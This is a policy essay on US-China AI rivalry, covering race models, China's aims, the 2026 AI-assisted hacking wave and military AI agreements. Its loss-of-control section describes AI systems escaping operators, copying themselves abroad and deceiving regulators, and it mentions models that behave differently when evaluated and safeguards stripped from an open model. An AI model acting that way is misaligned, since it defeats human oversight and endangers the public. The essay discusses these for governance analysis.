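*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race, though it predates current systems. In the model, each of *n* teams chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1 and has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the first powerful AI. It succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

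Each team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is at its maximum of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, which is the view expressed by the slogan "Better dead than Red."

If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the probability of disaster is

1 − μ/(*en*)

or zero when μ is at least as large as *en*. With μ = 2 and two fully hostile teams, the formula gives no risk at all. Five such teams bring the risk to 60 percent, and halving their enmity cuts it to 20 percent.

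Surprisingly, information increases the risk in the model. For two hostile teams with μ = 2, the risk rises from zero to 33 percent if each team knows its own capability, and to 42 percent if each also knows the other's. When both capabilities are known, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, so a leader takes fewer precautions when its rival is close. Published measurements of the gap between Chinese and American models could therefore increase the risk. However, the model only considers information about capability. In a stag hunt, information that the other side is showing restraint reduces the risk, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can hinder trust.

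*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also models two states that choose between racing and pausing, but allows one to be ahead. If a state that races wins, the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty, the paper's formulas make a joint pause stable once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. Neither state would pause while the other raced until that ratio reached about 8.9.

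A lead changes this considerably. If one state has an 88 percent chance of winning when both behave alike, it will pause whatever its rival does once the ratio passes about 1.4, but the follower will keep racing against a paused leader until the ratio reaches about 3.6. Between those values the leader stops and the follower tries to overtake, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. This outcome is uncomfortable for American supporters of a unilateral pause, since the United States is the leader. Two of the paper's seven contributors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Readers may therefore want to try a lower risk than 15 percent, though the affiliation doesn't affect the algebra.

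### What changes when more states take part

The political scientist Duncan Snidal found that concern about relative gains hinders cooperation less as the number of states grows. When there are only two states, one state's relative gain is the other's relative loss, but when there are more, two states that both benefit from an agreement gain relative to all the others.

Suppose that each state values an agreement at its own payoff minus the average payoff of all the other states. If the United States and China are the only states, an agreement that gives each of them 6 is worth nothing to either. If there are three more states and they get 0, the average payoff of the other four states is 1.5 from either country's perspective, so the agreement is worth 4.5 to both the United States and China.

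In an exchange between Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), Joseph Grieco objected that the assumptions behind Snidal's result let him avoid the realist argument, and Snidal answered with a further proof. In *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, Mosher (2003) argued that Snidal's analysis depended on two inaccurate assumptions.

The result is only partly reassuring for AI. Two countries build nearly all the most capable systems, so the situation is close to the two-state case, where relative gains matter most. Adding more states makes ordinary gains from cooperation valuable again, but a government that cares only about how it compares with others would still have no reason to fear a worldwide catastrophe, because the catastrophe would lower its own payoff and the average of the others by the same amount.

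Armstrong and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, since more teams usually raise the danger in their model. But the teams they add are competitors who could build the dangerous system first, while Snidal adds states against which a government compares itself. A multilateral agreement would do best to bring in countries such as Brazil or Singapore as members while keeping the number of teams racing to build such a system small.

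### What China seems to want

All these models depend on assumptions about what each side wants. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China was not racing towards AGI. Most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent. The leadership had not made AGI a national priority and wanted AI to raise productivity and move the economy away from cheap exports.

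Official plans support this. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on getting AI into different industries. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The state planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, technologies that many countries can use at once. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

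The Chinese government's handling of computing power is better evidence of its aims than its vocabulary. By May 2026 it had made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a state project to build AGI at scale would probably require. Chan (2026), in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, stresses that the competition is also about who uses the models and how, and cheap open models have helped China there.

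The heads of three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, have spoken of pursuing AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by May 2026, compared with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI.

China's shortage of chips makes this evidence harder to interpret. A government that badly wanted to reach superintelligence first but lacked the chips for the training runs would also talk about efficiency and adoption. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI says the strategy fits China's strengths, since the country has a strong industrial base and plenty of sector-specific data but fewer advanced chips. With more computing power, China could change its goals as well as its methods. Most of the evidence also predates the summer of 2026, when Kimi K3 brought Chinese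 developers closer to the frontier.

Beijing's policy on open weights is better evidence of its aims. It allowed Kimi K3's developer to release the model's weights, which American laboratories can download, and its October draft would license similar releases automatically. A government that expected its best model to bring a decisive advantage would be very unlikely to allow this. On balance, China seems to be seeking broad economic use of AI while trying to stay near the frontier. That judgment would have to change if China began to pool its chips in one project and keep its strongest models secret.

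### Limits of the game

The thresholds of 4 and 10 percent come from made-up payoffs and don't estimate any real danger. In the relative-gains version, the −10 for restraining alone may already include the fear of domination, and subtracting the rival's payoff would then count that fear twice.

The game is also played only once. If the two countries faced the same choice repeatedly, each could threaten to race forever after a betrayal. At *q* = 2 percent, a country that cheats would then get 8 now and −4 in every later round, while restraint would bring 6 in every round. Leaving aside the chance that a catastrophe ends the series, restraint is at least as good as cheating if each round matters at least a sixth as much as the one before it. But a country that believes the race ends in a decisive advantage expects no later rounds, so it loses one of the best reasons to keep a promise.

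Treating each country as one player is another simplification. Roussel and colleagues note that a party facing an election may prefer a short-term gain to the country's long-term interest. Companies also race each other. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that the main race is between American firms, an agreement with Beijing would remove one of those firms' arguments for speed but leave the commercial pressure in place. Governments also have options besides racing and pausing, such as continuing development while requiring more safety work.

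Finally, the game assumes that both countries know the correct value of *q*, but real governments act on their own estimates. If American officials put *q* at 12 percent and Chinese officials put it at 2 percent, the United States would hold back, China would race, and the more cautious country would get the worst result. The United States would then have a strong interest in raising China's estimate, for instance by sharing what American laboratories had learned from their own failures.

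## Dangers that China and other states share

Two rival governments have a reason to cooperate on a danger that would hurt both of them and that neither could deal with alone. They may still hold back if working together would teach the other side something useful. Leaving aside accidents with military AI, four dangers might meet these conditions: AI-assisted hacking, AI help with biological or chemical weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and disruption of the economy or public order.

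### The attacks of autumn 2026

The most recent evidence concerns hacking. Many of that autumn's attacks used Artex, a Chinese program for penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. Cornelißen explains in *ARTEX* (2026) that a main AI agent coordinates others that plan and carry out the attack. The agents can run on cheap models such as DeepSeek's. Artex was released as open-source software in July, and people were misusing it within weeks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a digest of security news.

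The attacks on South Korean banks came to light on 30 September. Smalley (2026) reports in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* that hackers broke into at least seven financial institutions and exposed the data of at least 68,000 people, including their incomes and borrowing history. President Lee Jae Myung said people could now hack easily "even without specialized skills". The American security company CrowdStrike thought a 26-year-old in China might be involved, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026).

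Artex's developer said the program was for security testing and withdrew it on 8 October, but by then other people had copies. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. About 90 percent first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belonged to researchers, so the total overstates the number run by attackers.

CrowdStrike says that a Chinese espionage group it calls Vapor Panda also used Artex, in a campaign that began on 17 October and targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. Its main targets were foreign ministries and other government offices. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group got into nine of the organisations and was active inside them. Cornelißen adds that the group probably used Artex to break into more organisations faster, and that its mission hadn't changed.

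On 4 December the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using AI to break into the systems of several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) notes that Beijing denies such accusations. The next day, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned that AI-assisted campaigns had been hitting government, law enforcement and other critical sectors worldwide since at least October. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) notes that the FBI did not identify the culprits.

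The size of the overall rise is harder to judge because, as ThreatRoundup points out, the FBI gave no count of incidents. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in a blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Only three weeks earlier, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), experts had seen a surge in newly discovered software flaws but no matching rise in attacks that exploited them. The NCSC attributes the rise in attacks to freely available hacking programs combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. AI has mainly made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, and the agency found nothing new in the weaknesses that attackers exploited. According to Martin's *UK cyber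 agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), it said that ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

### Why hacking both unites and divides

China has good reason to want fewer such attacks, because its hospitals, banks and power stations are vulnerable to the same methods and anyone can use a downloaded model to attack a target in any country. The figures from autumn 2026 cover other countries, so they don't show how much China suffered, but Chinese officials are worried. In September Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, wrote in the internet regulator's journal that cybersecurity was entering a phase of "AI versus AI".

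Other countries also need China's help against criminals. If the man behind the South Korean bank attacks does live in China, the South Korean police can't arrest him unless the Chinese police cooperate. Chinese investigators would likewise need foreign help to arrest a hacker in Seoul or Los Angeles.

Cooperation against hackers is difficult because governments hack each other too, often with the same tools as criminals. Deccan Chronicle's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), a Bloomberg story from August, reports that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began giving routine tasks to AI. No government that gets valuable intelligence this way will readily agree to stop. If Washington asked Beijing for help with a hacker, it would have to wonder whether the hacker worked for the Chinese state.

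Officials in each country also treat the other's models as risks. Chen named two American models, Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as risks to China's critical infrastructure, but he did not accuse anyone of having used them against China, according to Martin's *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (2026). *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (SecurityWeek, 2026) reports that the US government banned DeepSeek's products from federal civilian agencies in October and that China objected.

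The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China made the strongest American accusations in a joint report in November. They accuse Chinese developers of making powerful hacking abilities freely available. They cite an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which its maker had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

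The committees conclude that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. Their own example shows a gap of five months, which is consistent with the usual estimate of six. However, a gap of that size is no longer safe. Once the leading American models are dangerous, defenders have only about six months before anyone can download a similar model.

Chinese open-weight models are only part of the problem. The committees mention that the attacker in South Korea used a DeepSeek model, but *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that the attacker also used Anthropic's Claude. A ban on Chinese models would not have removed that tool. Anthropic can at least close an abuser's account, which DeepSeek can't do for a downloaded copy.

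Cooperation against hacking could easily help a rival. If one government told the other about an unfixed software flaw, the other could use it in an attack. Evidence of how an agency caught a group of spies would help the spies avoid detection next time. Warnings about criminal tools are safer to share, and some are already public. The FBI's December notice lists internet addresses from recent attacks and signs of Artex, such as the program's name in web traffic and new accounts that appear within seconds. Banks in Shanghai and Chicago can use the list equally well, but so can the attackers, and the FBI warns that they may disguise some of these signs.

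### Where official documents overlap

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, collected in April 2024, to look for shared worries. The documents include laws, technical standards and company papers. The study leaves out international declarations because governments write those for foreigners rather than their own people.

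Researchers who knew both languages read each document line by line and picked out 430 passages, which they labelled by the risk or policy involved. Two of them then independently graded how much the countries agreed on each topic. They rated the overlap strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there were also key differences, and weak if most of it reflected different understandings or emphases.

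On risks, the two countries agreed most about ordinary product quality. Both wanted AI systems to work reliably and users to know what they were dealing with. Agreement was moderate on dangerous capabilities and weak cybersecurity, and weak only on privacy. The countries agreed less on policy, with weak overlap on risk assessments and information disclosure, both of which a serious safety agreement would probably need.

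Countries can describe a danger in similar words without sharing an interest. Siddiqui and colleagues, for example, found common ground on preventing the theft of model weights, but each country worries about theft by the other, which gives them little to cooperate on.

The study is also out of date. About 85 percent of the American passages came from executive-branch documents, above all President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded. China has published three versions of its AI Safety Governance Framework, each of which discusses catastrophic risks. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with documents from 2026. A new comparison would probably find more concern about extreme risks on the Chinese side and less on the American side, at least in official texts.

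### Help with biological and chemical weapons

Whoever released a contagious pathogen could not keep it out of their own country. China would be badly exposed because of its crowded cities and international transport links. If the culprits had used a Chinese open-weight model, China would also face a diplomatic disaster. Chemical weapons do most of their harm where they are released, but a published model could spread the knowledge of how to make them anywhere.

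Siddiqui and colleagues found quite strong overlap on the danger of AI helping someone make a weapon, but the United States and China approached it differently. The Biden order focused on how much AI would add to what someone could already do using the internet. A Chinese state think tank tested models for more than 20 kinds of forbidden content, with hazardous chemicals in the same category as gambling and pornography. A model that refused to name a nerve agent could pass that test and still help a chemist with the hard parts of making one, as long as the chemist never used its name.

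Chinese thinking has since moved closer to the American approach. The regulator's standards body included AI-made weapons in a draft standard in 2024 and removed them from a later draft, but the Framework has covered them since September 2024. Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 of the Framework perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training inevitably gives AI models knowledge with both peaceful and military uses. That acknowledgement and the entry on dangerous microbes in the October draft export controls are decent evidence of concern, although regulators still seem to pay more attention to political content.

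Cooperation would need care because testing whether a model can help make a pathogen requires experts to write questions about the difficult steps, and a full set of questions would be useful to a weapons programme. The two governments could agree on which abilities are unacceptable, have each country test its own models, and share methods for removing dangerous material from training data, all without exchanging the questions.

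### Loss of control

An AI system that escaped its operators could copy itself onto computers in other countries, so no government could be sure of containing it alone. The escape may well start outside China, because American companies have the most capable models. China would then suffer from a failure its regulators couldn't prevent, and a system outside the Party's control would be running on Chinese territory.

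In 2024 Siddiqui and colleagues found only some concern in China about models that copy themselves or evade human oversight, and much wider discussion in the United States. The gap has since narrowed. The 2026 version of the Framework warns that AI is beginning to improve itself. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, warned against letting AI do so without human oversight. China still has no binding rule on the subject, so the evidence that Beijing worries about it comes mostly from speeches and guidance.

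Scientists from the two countries have agreed on more than their governments have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are a series of unofficial meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes their first statements. In 2023 the participants called for coordinated global action and asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In 2024 they warned that unsafe AI could pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". They also proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval or deceiving regulators.

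These scientists speak only for themselves, and people who think the danger is overblown are less likely to attend. The statements don't commit either government to anything, but they show that Chinese and Western experts can agree on specific dangers. Some of the ideas have also reached industry. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 includes self-copying and deception in its definition of loss of control.

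Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains that this worked because both sides gained from preventing accidents and because the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapon secrets.

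AI safety methods are hard to separate from the technology they protect. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, a standard way to make them behave, has made them both safer and more useful. A better method of controlling AI agents could likewise let a rival deploy more of them. It would probably still be worth sharing if the rival's agents would otherwise escape human control.

### Jobs and public order

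AI could also cause mass unemployment or spread rumours that set off unrest. The Chinese government is concerned about both. Version 2.0 of the Framework predicts "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor", whereas the first version had only a vague remark about changing views on employment. Chen's article lists six major risks from AI, and the first is the threat to political, institutional and ideological security. He accuses "hostile forces" of using AI to invent political rumours and incite confrontation.

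Little of this harm needs an international solution. Layoffs in Ohio don't directly cause layoffs in Guangdong, and each government can retrain workers or support the unemployed on its own. Effects that do cross borders often make the countries competitors. If Chinese factories automate faster, for example, they may take export orders from American ones.

Countries disagree even more about public order. A Western government could help China trace a fraudster who used fake videos, but it would regard many of the people Chen calls hostile forces as dissidents. The House committees have a similar fear about China, and warn that American companies that adopt Chinese models also bring in the influence of developers who answer to Beijing. Each government sees the other's models as a source of political influence, so protecting one country's public order may mean keeping out the other's products.

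Sharing research on employment would reveal almost nothing of military value. Employment is therefore an easy subject for a conference, but the two governments would have little reason to make binding promises about it.

### What rivals could work on together

Bucknall and colleagues asked which kinds of technical safety work rivals could do together without helping each other too much. They considered four possible harms: the work could make AI in general more dangerous, give the rival a particular advantage, expose secrets, or let the rival sabotage something. They then judged how likely each harm was in four areas of research. They based these judgments on argument and past examples, not experiments, and didn't compare the benefits of each area.

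Shared protocols looked promising because they mostly record what everyone already knows. The two countries could agree, for example, on what counts as an AI incident or how developers should protect model weights without revealing details of their own security. Research on ways to verify claims about AI systems also looked promising, although a dishonest partner could try to build in a weakness that would let it cheat.

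Joint testing and shared infrastructure were riskier. Testers look for techniques that draw out a model's hidden abilities, and a rival could use them to improve its own systems. Computers that the two countries set aside for safety research could also be used to train a dangerous model. Bucknall and colleagues don't rule out cooperation in either area, and they think tests for false or biased answers would be safe enough to share.

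China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) describes similar advice from some experts at a Brookings Institution discussion in October 2026. Matt Sheehan suggested technical exchanges on testing for loss of control, including testing models that behave differently when they detect that they are being evaluated. He argued that this could improve safety without binding either side. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thought arms control was the wrong model for now because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. He preferred standards and guidelines.

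Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, argued in July that the United States should keep talking to China about AI because the talks reveal what China is doing. She asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Her argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but Chinese officials can read it too, and it gives them a reason to say as little as possible.

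### Which shared interest is strongest

The table ranks the four dangers by how good a basis they offer for an agreement. The ranking is a judgment, and the order of the middle two is debatable.

| Danger | How harm crosses borders | Evidence that Beijing is worried | Risk of helping a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Biological weapons | The pathogen spreads by itself | Moderate | High for test questions, low for agreed limits |
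| 2. Loss of control | The system copies itself abroad | Moderate, mostly from speeches and guidance | Moderate |
| 3. Criminal hacking | Attackers can reach any country | Strong | High for unfixed flaws, low for warnings about criminal tools |
| 4. Jobs and public order | Mostly through trade and online content | Strong | Low |

Keeping biological weapons away from terrorists is the strongest shared interest. Both governments would lose from a pandemic, and neither could use one against the other without great danger to itself. The same is true of losing control of AI, but officials disagree much more about how likely that is. Chemical weapons would rank below both, since an attack in one country might do no harm in the other.

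Beijing cares a great deal about jobs and public order, but they are the weakest basis for international cooperation because a government can worry about them without needing a foreign partner.

Hacking ranks only third because each state wants to stop criminals while keeping its own ability to attack. It may still lead to the first practical cooperation, because officials usually make time for problems they already face. Banks and ministries were dealing with AI-assisted break-ins throughout the autumn, whereas nobody has yet used AI to start a pandemic. Cooperation would most likely cover warnings about criminal tools and help with arrests, but not state espionage.

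## Military AI and human control of weapons

Military use of AI could also start or widen a war that neither China nor the United States wants. Their presidents have twice reached an understanding about keeping humans in control, in November 2024 and November 2026. Each is only a sentence or two long, so the exact wording matters.

### How AI could start an unwanted war

AI can find a target and recommend a strike in seconds. A commander who expects the enemy to work at that speed has a reason to let software decide, because waiting for a human could mean losing the ships or missiles needed to fire back. If both sides do this, they could exchange fire several times before anyone senior hears about the first shot. Similarly, in May 2010 automated trading programs helped push American share prices down by about 9 percent within minutes. Stock exchanges now halt trading automatically in such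 cases, but nobody can halt fighting between two navies that way.

Governments in a crisis also send signals with their forces. A captain who turns back just short of a disputed line may be showing restraint, but software trained to spot preparations for an attack could miss that signal. If a drone comes too close, the other side can't tell whether the approach is a deliberate signal or a malfunction. Still, drones can sometimes calm a crisis. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because he thought it disproportionate to kill people over an uncrewed aircraft.

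Errors in warning systems are more dangerous because they can involve nuclear weapons. In September 1983, the Soviet warning system reported five American missiles after its satellites detected sunlight reflected off clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles.

A simple calculation shows why the timing of an alarm matters. Suppose an AI warning system detects every real attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in 100,000, the probability that an alarm is real is

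0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.001) ≈ 1 percent

In a crisis, the chance of attack might rise to one in 1,000 a day. The same alarm then has about an even chance of being real, and officers have more reason to act on it just when a mistake would do the most harm. AI could help by reducing false alarms. If it cut them to one in 100,000 days, an alarm in the same crisis would be real 99 percent of the time. But engineers have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to test such a system on, so officers could easily trust it too much.

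Military AI can also make it unclear who ordered an attack. If a Chinese naval drone fired on an American ship, officials in Washington would have to work out whether Beijing had ordered the attack, a local commander had exceeded orders, someone had hacked the drone or the software had failed. Beijing might not know either. It would also have a strong incentive to blame the software for a deliberate attack, so Washington might not believe a truthful explanation.

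Yang (2026), in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*, reports on a lecture in Beijing by Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute. Geiss thought a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now, but said countries broadly agreed that humans must control the use of force and that AI should stay out of nuclear command and control.

### What the leaders agreed

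According to the White House, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's account also included the nuclear commitment.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described their understanding on military AI in a television interview, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports from Reuters. He called AI "SI", for super intelligence, as the Trump administration now does. He put the understanding in three ways:

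- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The first version covers every military decision, while the other two cover only major action. Bessent doesn't run the armed forces and was speaking from memory, so relying heavily on any one phrase would be a mistake.

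| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Major military action, or possibly any military decision |
| What it asks for | Human control | Human involvement |
| Evidence | Written accounts from both governments | Bessent's interview |
| Does China's account confirm it? | Yes | No |

China's account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military decisions. It quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This is Xi's usual phrase for AI in general, and Xinhua presents it as his proposal, not as something the two men agreed on. The account is compatible with what Bessent said, and Xi may well have agreed to more in private,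 but a diplomat who wanted to hold China to the 2026 understanding would have no Chinese text to cite.

The Lima understanding is firmer but very narrow, because it covers the decision to fire but not the systems that inform it. A president with only a few minutes to respond to an AI system's false warning would still control the decision. The Biden administration's own 2022 nuclear policy went further by keeping a human involved in every action critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision.

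The Shenzhen understanding is broader, but its reach depends largely on what counts as "major". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. A missile attack on an air base is surely major, but jamming a satellite, hacking a port or firing on a patrol boat from a single drone may not be. An unwanted war is most likely to grow from smaller clashes like these. Two of Bessent's versions would also allow a commander to approve an operation and then let AI choose the targets for a week, because a human was involved in the launch.

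"Involved" is also a weaker term than "control". Specialists say a human is "in the loop" if the weapon can't strike without that person's approval, and "on the loop" if the person watches and can step in. An officer who approves hundreds of AI recommendations in an hour is technically in the loop but may have very little control over the strikes.

If both sides came to rely on the Shenzhen understanding, Washington could assume that a person had approved any serious Chinese strike, and so mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack. The two armed forces would then need a fast way to tell each other about accidents.

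### Who answers the phone

The two defence ministries have had a direct telephone line since 2008, but China has often refused contact at tense moments.

| Date | Event | China's response |
|---|---|---|
| April 2001 | A Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collide near Hainan | The US ambassador can't reach senior officials for hours |
| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House, visits Taiwan | Beijing cancels or suspends three sets of military talks |
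| February 2023 | The US shoots down a Chinese balloon | The defence minister declines a call from his American counterpart |
| November 2024 | The US sells more arms to Taiwan | The defence minister declines a meeting |

Kurt Campbell, then the White House's top Asia official, complained in 2021 that hotlines to Beijing had sometimes rung in empty rooms. Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, describes the last refusal in the table as the first breakdown in a year. The refusal came within days of the Lima understanding, so the presidents' promise did not keep the military channel open.

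China is reluctant to use crisis lines. Its officials have long argued that these lines encourage the United States to take risks near the Chinese coast by making those risks seem safer. Beijing also withholds contact to show displeasure. A Chinese officer who does answer a call may have no authority to say anything until the leadership has decided on a position. That could take hours, which is far too slow if automated systems are already exchanging fire.

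In September 2026 the Chinese and U.S. militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, describes the Chinese government's one-page statement as light on details. Nothing published so far indicates that the memorandum mentions AI, and it is separate from the AI incident channel the presidents agreed on at the same summit.

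US and Chinese officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), which reproduces the Pentagon's account, says they discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly. China's defence ministry said the aim was to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). Neither account mentions the memorandum, and no report of a signing seems to have appeared by early December. The Russian magazine Profile, relaying a South China Morning Post report, blamed the delay on disagreements within the Trump administration.

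The memorandum would be most useful if it specified who must answer, how quickly, and what they may say before their leaders have met. A standard message for one side to report that one of its own uncrewed systems has malfunctioned would also help. The officials at the Washington meeting were a Pentagon director and a senior colonel. They can write a procedure, but only China's top leaders can ensure that someone follows it during a crisis over Taiwan.

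Routine contact between the Chinese and US militaries is going better. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) reports that officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November and reviewed how well both sides had kept their rules for encounters at sea and in the air. Those rules date from 2014 and 2015 and rely largely on crews talking to each other by radio. Extending them to drones would be a modest step that officers at this level could draft.

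### Which weapons China would ban

In December 2021 China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, told a UN conference that great powers in particular "should exercise restraint in developing AI weapon systems", as the South China Morning Post reported. China says it supports a treaty on autonomous weapons, but would ban very few of them. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides these weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has five traits, which China first proposed in 2018.

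| Trait | Meaning | What would keep a weapon outside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill | It carries only sensors or jammers |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task | A human has control over part of the task |
| No way to stop it | Nobody can end the operation once it starts | It has an off switch |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | It selects its targets |
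| Evolution | It learns by itself and gains abilities beyond what people expect | Its software doesn't change in use |

China proposes banning only weapons with all five traits. Hardly any armed force would want such a weapon, because it would be as dangerous to its owners as to the enemy. International law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so the ban would add little. The paper's list of traits is "not limited to" these five, but if a weapon must have every trait to be banned, adding more would make the ban narrower.

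Under the paper's definition, an acceptable weapon can be highly autonomous, provided that humans can suspend it at any time and that it complies with the laws of war. Each country would decide for itself how to meet these conditions. Many realistic weapons would be neither acceptable nor unacceptable. For example, if an enemy jams the radio link to a drone swarm, nobody can suspend it, so it isn't acceptable. But if the drones can tell tanks from buses and choose their targets accordingly, the swarm isn't unacceptable either. The paper doesn't specify what rule would apply, even though jamming is routine in modern war.

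Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that the narrow definition leaves room for many of the weapons China is developing. He thinks that in practice it would allow a human to supervise a weapon without approving each target. He notes that China supports a binding treaty only "when conditions are ripe", meaning after states have agreed on definitions and scope. They have been arguing about both for more than a decade, so this condition could postpone a treaty indefinitely. Mako adds that other major powers are similarly secretive about their weapons and equally keen to keep their options open.

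### China's choices at summits and the UN

China endorsed the 2023 statement from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, a series that the Netherlands and South Korea started, but not the statements from 2024 or 2026. At The Hague in February 2023, it joined the United States and about 60 other countries in a general call for responsible use. In Seoul in September 2024, a similar number of countries, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration, and both China and the United States declined. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but feared falling behind their adversaries.

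Judging by the first two summits, China seems to prefer general promises to detailed ones. The third summit is weaker evidence of a distinctly Chinese position, because the United States made the same choice as China.

At the United Nations, China has been less obstructive than the United States or Russia. In November 2025, according to the Lieber Institute, 156 states supported a General Assembly resolution on finishing the groundwork for rules on autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained. Later that month, China's *Working paper* (2025) called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons "the most appropriate forum" for the subject. This 1980 treaty restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. It includes the main military powers, but its members decide by consensus, so China could block any proposal it opposed.

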